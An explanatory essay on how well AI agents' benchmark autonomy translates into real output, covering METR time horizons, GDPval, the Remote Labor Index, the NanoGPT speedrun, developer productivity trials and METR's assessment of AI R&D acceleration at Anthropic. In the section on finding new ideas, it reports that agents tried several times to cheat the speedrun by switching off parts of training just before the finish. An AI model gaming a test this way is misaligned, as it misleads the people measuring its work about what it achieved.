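Delegated tasks can also be vague or impossible, which proportionally lowers the 80% horizon most. If 15% of the October requests were impossible to fulfill, agents succeeded on 54% of the feasible tasks in the shorter group and 41% in the longer one. The same two-point calculation then gives a 50% horizon of 3.5 hours instead of 2.2, and an 80% horizon of 33 minutes instead of 16. METR removes such tasks from its suite when it finds them. But Naam's 16 minutes already includes an allowance for them, so they can't explain much of the gap he reports.

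The standard of success may explain more of the gap. Claude Sonnet 4.5's 50% horizon was about six times shorter when project maintainers, rather than automatic tests, judged its patches. If people inside AI companies are as demanding as those maintainers, this factor and the one for familiarity with the code would together produce a gap of 30 to 108 times, enough to explain all of the gap Naam found. Both factors come from small studies of older models and may partly overlap, so this is only a plausible explanation.

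If that is right, METR's chart can be accurate for its own tasks, and Naam's practical warning still holds for employers who apply the chart to their own staff's work.

Naam's claim that the gap is growing is harder to assess. If performance on real work improved at the same pace as on the benchmark, a 33-fold gap would stay constant, and real work would lag by five doublings, or about 22 months at METR's rate. Naam reports that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly than that from June to October. The two-point estimate, though uncertain, also shows slower growth in the 80% horizon, but the 50% horizon has roughly kept pace with METR's trend. Whether the gap is growing therefore depends on how reliable an agent has to be.

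OpenAI's researchers value their agents even though the agents fail more than half the time. In a survey of 101 of these researchers, the median respondent would have given up 40% of the team's staff, or 30% of its computing power, to keep the agents for three months. Infobae reports that 27 of 28 researchers would rather have the newest internal model than a mid-career engineer assisted by a 2024 model. These are hypothetical trades, and the respondents work for the company that sells the agents. But the preference makes sense if a failed attempt takes little of the researcher's time. Failures that aren't obvious take more, and TechRadar notes that work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a lot of effort to correct.

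### Paid work in other professions

OpenAI's GDPval, from 2025, covers work outside AI research, with tasks from 44 occupations, such as writing a legal brief or preparing a nursing care plan. The tasks took experts about seven hours on average. Other experts compare the model's work with a professional's without knowing which is which. At launch, they rated the work of the best model, Claude Opus 4.1, as good as or better than the professional's in just under half of the comparisons.

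The comparison captures much that an automatic test misses, since a grader can mark down an ugly slide or an argument a client wouldn't follow. But the model gets the relevant files and a clear request, and hands in one piece of work. In a real office, finding out what the client wants is often part of the job. Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026) praises GDPval's realism, which took hundreds of experts and probably millions of dollars, but argues that complex benchmarks are a fundamentally flawed way to predict when AI will be able to do people's jobs.

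OpenAI has since built a second version of the benchmark from longer workflows in real consulting, finance and design projects. OpenAI reports in *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* that GPT-6.2 Astra leads the models it tested and scores 6.2 percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra, released less than three months earlier. It also used 22% fewer output tokens. The benchmark is internal, so outsiders can't repeat the test, and a gain in points doesn't show how often a client would accept the work. In Epoch AI's trial on real office tasks, none of six models met its standard for an employee, which suggests that models are still far from routinely producing acceptable work.

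*Remote Labor Index* (2025), by Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, tests agents on 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, in fields such as architecture, video animation and game development. The average project took the freelancer about 29 hours and cost about $630. Agents received the same brief and files as the freelancers, and people judged whether a reasonable client would accept the agent's work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

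The best agent, Manus, passed 6 of the 240 projects (2.5%). The true rate for projects of this kind could be between about 1% and 5%. This result is from October 2025, before any of the 2026 models, so it is useful as a starting point for a trend but a poor guide to what agents can do now.

Agents did far worse on these projects than on GDPval, even though the two tests date from at most about a month apart and both used human judges. The projects were several times longer, and many required a video, a 3D model or a playable game instead of a document. An agent that can't watch its video as a client would may not notice that the video is unusable.

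### Hours of experiments with a measurable goal

Some research has a clear measure of success but no prescribed method, such as making a program faster or a model more accurate. *Beyond Final Scores* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Chinese company Meituan and the University of Chinese Academy of Sciences, tested seven models on 36 such tasks, three times each. The agents had between two and 12 hours per task to improve a solution that worked but was deliberately poor. A scorer then rated the result from 0 to 1 by comparing it with the starting point and an expert's solution. All the models ran in the same harness, in June and July 2026.

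Claude Opus 4.7 did best, averaging 0.739, with GPT-5.5 at 0.663 and Gemini 3.1 Pro at 0.652. The models differed more in consistency than in peak performance. The strongest and weakest were 0.237 apart on average, but only 0.122 apart when each was judged by its best attempt out of three. Opus 4.7 cost about $90 per task, while GPT-5.5 cost $16.50, and its best attempts averaged 0.772, just short of Opus 4.7's 0.790.

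Li and colleagues also scored three parts of the process:

- Solution framing is how quickly the agent finds a direction that leads to a strong result.
- Execution is how reliably its changes run and give correct output.
- Feedback control is how well it keeps its gains and recovers when a change makes things worse.

Execution scores were all high, from 0.880 to 0.967. Solution framing scores were much lower, from 0.473 to 0.612, and were lowest (0.370) on the four tasks that involved writing code for graphics chips. When the agents developed models, they almost always produced something that ran, but they had the most trouble keeping their improvements. Writing working code was therefore seldom the main obstacle for these agents, which lost more by pursuing weak ideas or failing to build on good ones.

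When agents could draw on what they had learned from other tasks, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's average rose by 0.093, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's fell by 0.017. Notes from earlier work can pass on wrong conclusions as well as useful discoveries.

METR's expenditure horizon compares the value for money of agents and people, which these scores don't measure. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become* describes it as the budget at which an agent and a person achieve the same improvement. Agents are better value below that budget and people above it. The budget covers salaries, the agent's running costs and the computing power for experiments.

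METR estimated how much human work it takes to make progress on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as fast as possible. Since May 2024, volunteers have cut the training time from about 45 minutes to under two, in 82 recorded steps. METR interviewed two of the most active contributors and had Claude Opus 4.6 estimate the effort behind each step. Both methods gave about 16 hours of work for each 1% gain in speed. That is roughly $2,500 at $150 an hour, though METR stresses that the estimate is very uncertain. Most of the contributors' time had gone into ideas that didn't work.

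The agents started from a highly optimized record from March 2026 and could spend up to $10,000 per run. GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 made no real improvement, as their apparent gains turned out to be noise. GPT-5.5 made training about 1% faster, and Claude Opus 4.8 made it about 1.5% faster. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. At the human rate, $10,000 would buy a gain of about 4%, so people use a large budget much more effectively than these agents do.

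People had put an estimated $250,000 of work into the speedrun, so these agents could replace only a small part of it. METR did not test newer models such as Claude Opus 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol, and it tested agents working alone, while most researchers use them as assistants. The Decoder describes a hypothetical curve from METR in which a person who delegates well does better than either the agent or the person working separately. Nobody has measured that curve, and in some of METR's earlier work, people with AI did worse than people without it.

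### Finding a new idea and judging whether it works

The speedrun's maintainer thought about 70% of the agents' ideas could in principle go into the project. He called one of GPT-5.5's low-level optimizations the "coolest one", but described most of the others as parameter tweaking. The agents also tried to cheat several times, for example by switching off parts of the training just before the finish.

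Li and colleagues found even less originality. They used language models to judge each model's best solution to each task, and only three of the 252 solutions qualified as a novel approach. The rest mainly adapted or combined known techniques. But the tasks rewarded higher scores and gave no credit for novelty, and an engineer with a deadline would also try known techniques first. Agents might behave differently if asked for a new method.

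In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave more open questions to agents running Claude Opus 4.8. The questions came from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference, so the agents couldn't look up the answers. The agents did all the engineering themselves, but the researchers who wrote the papers rejected both results. A further run with GPT-5.6 Sol on one of the papers went similarly. Two papers are too few for a success rate, and researchers may favour their own approach to a question, though they are well placed to notice when an experiment doesn't support its conclusion.

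OpenAI's researchers describe a similar weakness in their own agents. Infobae reports that they complain the agents lack "research taste" and produce "AI slop" that people have to check closely before spending more computing power on it. High-level planning made up only a minimal share of the agents' output in the September report, so people rarely asked them to set the direction.

Agents may be starting to contribute ideas to pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Researchers who worked on this stage for GPT-6 Astra credited people with all of its central ideas. For GPT-6.2 Astra, they described developing ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said Codex had identified key insights. Another said the main idea was their own but only began to work well after Codex suggested a change. Researchers in post-training and safety monitoring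 credited people with every idea they named for both models.

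## Has greater autonomy on benchmarks led to more finished output?

Coding agents complete nearly half of the two-to-four-hour tasks OpenAI's researchers give them. The research finishes sooner only if the time saved isn't lost elsewhere. Someone may have to check the agent's work, colleagues may have to agree on what to do with it, and nobody may want the finished product. Output therefore needs its own measurements, such as how many hours a task takes and how many people use the result.

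### How much one faster step speeds up a job

Suppose a programmer spends half of an eight-hour job writing code and the other half planning, reviewing and talking to colleagues. If AI makes the coding ten times faster, it takes 24 minutes instead of four hours. The rest still takes four hours, so the job takes 4.4 hours and goes about 1.8 times as fast. If AI speeds up a share s of the work by a factor of k, then:

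overall speedup = 1 / (1 − s + s/k)

When coding is half of the job (s = 1/2), the job can go at most twice as fast, even if the coding becomes instant. Time spent checking the agent's code reduces the gain further. One hour of checking brings the job to 5.4 hours, a speedup of 1.5, and 3.6 hours would eliminate the gain.

The formula also assumes that the programmer can use the saved time. If the code then waits two days for a colleague's approval, the customer gets it barely sooner.

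### METR's trials with open-source developers

METR ran a randomized trial between February and June 2025 to test whether AI tools helped experienced open-source developers on their own projects. The developers listed tasks they planned to do, METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one, and the developers recorded how long each task took. Random assignment prevented developers from using AI only on easy tasks, which would have made it look more helpful than it was.

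In a study by METR (2025), tasks took developers 19% longer with AI, although they thought it was making them faster. METR describes the result as a snapshot of early-2025 AI in one setting. The study covered 246 tasks, according to Domenic, a participant who worked on jsdom, an attempt to write most of a web browser engine in JavaScript. People who know a project as well as these developers already work quickly, so AI can save them less time.

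Trials of earlier tools had found gains. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) combined three company experiments that gave a random subset of 4,867 developers a tool that suggests code as they type. Those with access completed 26% more tasks (95% interval roughly 6% to 46%). These developers were company employees, and the experiments counted finished tasks instead of hours per task, so both results can be right.

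METR began a second trial in August 2025 with newer tools. It had 57 developers, 143 projects and over 800 tasks. METR (2026) gives these results alongside the first:

| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Ten of the same developers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| 47 new developers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

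Both of the later intervals include zero. METR still thinks AI was probably speeding developers up by then, and that the trial underestimated the speedup because many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back certain tasks in case METR assigned those tasks to the group without AI. One admitted avoiding tasks that would take two hours with AI and 20 hours without it.

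For example, suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and doesn't change the time for the other six, so it saves four hours out of 20, or 20%. If the developer keeps those four tasks out of the trial, METR measures no effect.

METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50, so developers got less in return for giving up AI during the study. Some developers ran an agent on one task while they worked on another, so they had trouble reporting how long each task took. If they counted the same two hours for both tasks, AI would look slower than it was.

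*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026) tries to correct for the missing tasks and people. It estimates a speedup of about 20%, using values its author deliberately chose from the high end. This is a useful rough figure for late 2025, but it depends on guesses about work METR never observed.

Surveys avoid the problem of refusals, but METR (2026) warns that respondents have difficulty answering complex quantitative questions accurately. In a survey it ran in May, METR asked separately about speed and the value of the work. A programmer might use AI to build a chart in one hour instead of ten, but if the chart was never worth ten hours, the gain in value is much less than tenfold.

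### A company that tried to double its output

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set its engineers a target of using AI to double merged pull requests per engineer within 12 months. The company paid for AI coding tools without limits on users or tokens.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) covers 802 developers at one company and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. Output barely changed when the company announced its target, which it roughly reached in the tenth month. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept rising with experience, doubling only after about nine months of use.

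Early adopters were already far more productive than their coworkers before they used AI, so comparing users with non-users would have attributed that difference to AI. He and colleagues instead compared each developer's output with the same person's output in earlier months, and used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed to account for other changes at the company. If a developer went from 10 pull requests a month to 18 while those coworkers went from 10 to 12, the estimated effect of AI would be a factor of 1.8/1.2, or 1.5.

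The increase in pull requests doesn't seem to come from people splitting one change into several small ones, which a target like this encourages. The additional pull requests were larger than before and contained proportionally more new features and bug fixes. Extra working days account for at most a fifth of the increase.

Much of the extra work fell on reviewers. Each handled about twice as many pull requests, and a growing share of human reviews were approvals without a comment. Within months, automatic reviews covered more of the code than human reviews did. Developers reverted merged changes no more often than before, and fixes after merging also stayed flat. This is reassuring about obvious bugs, but code can be hard to maintain even if nobody reverts it. A reviewer with twice the workload might approve many of the patches that maintainers rejected in METR's study.

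He and his colleagues consider this strong evidence that using AI raises the number of pull requests, but they don't claim to know the exact size of the effect. Developers chose when to start using the tools and how much to use them, and someone with a lot of straightforward work coming up had more reason to start. They also cite a study of 16,223 Microsoft engineers, which found about 40% more pull requests in the weeks when an engineer used AI most. That study has a similar problem, because engineers may have used AI more in those weeks because they were busy.

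The result is probably near the upper end of what other companies can expect, because few give their engineers unlimited AI. The gains were concentrated in newer parts of the company's code and barely visible in the old parts. METR's second trial doesn't show that pattern. Its new developers brought smaller and less mature projects than the original group, but their measured speedup was smaller. The intervals overlap too much to tell the two groups apart.

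### From code to software that people use

Merging a pull request is only one step toward a finished product. In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed over 100,000 GitHub developers from writing code to releasing a new version. They covered three generations of tools: autocomplete, agents that work alongside a developer, and agents that work on a task alone. The table compares the output of developers who had adopted all three with what they would have produced without any.

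| Measure | Output with AI, relative to output without it |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Autocomplete raised commits to 1.4 times the original level, supervised agents to 2.4 times, and agents working alone to 2.8 times. Agents working alone are the closest to what autonomy benchmarks test, but they added the smallest proportional increase over the previous level.

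Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with "weak links", the stages where a person still has to do something before the work can move on. They estimate how easily AI output can replace human effort at each stage and get an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, where zero would mean not at all. For a single stage that gives both inputs equal weight, that elasticity leads to:

output = (½ × A^−3 + ½ × H^−3)^(−1/3)

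Here A is the work arriving from the previous stage and H is the human effort at this one, both starting at 1. If A doubles and H stays the same, output rises by 21%. If A grows tenfold, output rises by 26%, and no further increase in A adds noticeably more. This limit is even tighter than in the eight-hour job because the reviewers have no saved hours to move to the remaining work, as the programmer did.

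More releases also don't necessarily mean more use. Demirer and colleagues counted new apps in the Apple App Store, the Google Play Store, the Chrome Web Store and SourceForge, a site for downloading programs. The number has grown since mid-2025, sharply at Apple and Chrome but hardly at all at SourceForge. Total use of new apps in their first three months hasn't grown in any of the four, and a larger share of new apps don't reach even a modest audience. The additional apps may be poor, or people may not have found them yet, and the data don't show which.

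The GitHub estimates come from matching each person who adopted a tool with someone who was similarly active in the same week one year earlier, when fewer people had AI. The two groups followed similar paths before adoption, and as a check, Demirer and colleagues ran the same analysis on coding tools without AI. But matching can't account for a developer who adopts an agent because a large project is about to begin, and who would have written more code anyway. Releases also take longer than commits, so some of the benefit of the newest tools may not have appeared yet.

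The app store figures are weaker evidence about causes because they only show what happened to the totals after mid-2025. They also leave out software that companies write for themselves or sell to other businesses, which is what the engineers in He and colleagues' study produced. An improvement in that kind of work could be valuable without affecting the app store figures.

All of this evidence is about software. Robot deployment figures, such as DYNA's 200,000 folded towels, measure output but not how much more laundry gets done per employee.

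### Is AI speeding up AI research at Anthropic?

An AI company's finished product is a better model, so how fast its models improve is a measure of its output. Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR examined whether AI had sped up that improvement at Anthropic. METR had access to internal test scores, training data and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. It published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) on 5 November.

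METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. Its main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before. The data include three recent models that Anthropic has not released.

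The lower end of the estimate should be taken seriously. Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and that including other companies' models lowers it to 1.4. Anthropic may just have been catching up with its rivals. Luisa Rodriguez of 80,000 Hours reports that Toby Ord also objects, reading the same scores as a rise of about 1.4 times. Claude Mythos came from a much larger training run than earlier models, and such runs usually bring a one-off jump. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replied that the scores aren't METR's main reason for its conclusion.

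Outsiders can't check those other reasons because Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from the public report. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepts that this makes METR's work harder to verify. He says the details are commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. He also agrees that AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, but says it is hard to tell exactly how much.

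METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, a figure it calls very uncertain. If Anthropic's pace of progress has doubled, a simple 80/20 split of the increase implies that it would have progressed at about 1.2 times its old rate without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration, though it thinks causes other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

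The economist Karthik Tadepalli accepts that progress has sped up but disputes the 80%. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, points to the computing power that researchers use to test ideas. If AI lets them produce more ideas, the company has a strong incentive to buy more computing power to test them. He illustrates this with a model by the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt:

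progress ∝ labour^0.55 × R&D compute^0.45

To double progress with the same computing power, Anthropic would need about 3.5 times as much labour, counting work by both people and AI. It would need only twice as much if computing power also doubled. When Tadepalli counts the additional computing power separately, the share due to AI falls below 50%, and he says this doesn't depend on the exact equation.

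Part of the disagreement is about how to assign credit. If Anthropic bought the computing power because AI had made it more useful, one could reasonably credit AI with some of the result. The difference matters more for predictions because, if Tadepalli is right, better AI alone won't sustain the current pace, and Anthropic will also have to keep expanding the computing power it uses for experiments.

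Anthropic's employees give much higher figures for their own work. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the company's best internal model said it made them about 12 times as productive on average, twice what staff had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. The figures came from informal Slack polls and interviews. Infobae reports that METR considered the poll answers very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into them and speeding up individual employees doesn't speed up the whole company by the same amount.

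If employees were 12 times as fast at 55% of their work and no faster at the rest, the formula for the eight-hour job implies that they would finish all of it only twice as fast. So the employees could be right about the tasks they had in mind without contradicting METR's estimate.

The amount of code written has also risen sharply. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. METR's Thomas Kwa (2026) put this figure into several standard economic models, and all of them implied that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output. He assumed that each line was as good and as concise as before, which is a large assumption given that developers on GitHub wrote 17 times as many lines but published only 1.3 times as many releases. Others at METR disagree with his conclusion.

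The 1.9 figure is a benchmark result, so some of the improvement may not carry over to less tidy work. The index could also miss real gains. METR notes that improvement in models' maths scores hasn't sped up much, even though AI has begun to solve problems that mathematicians had been stuck on for decades.
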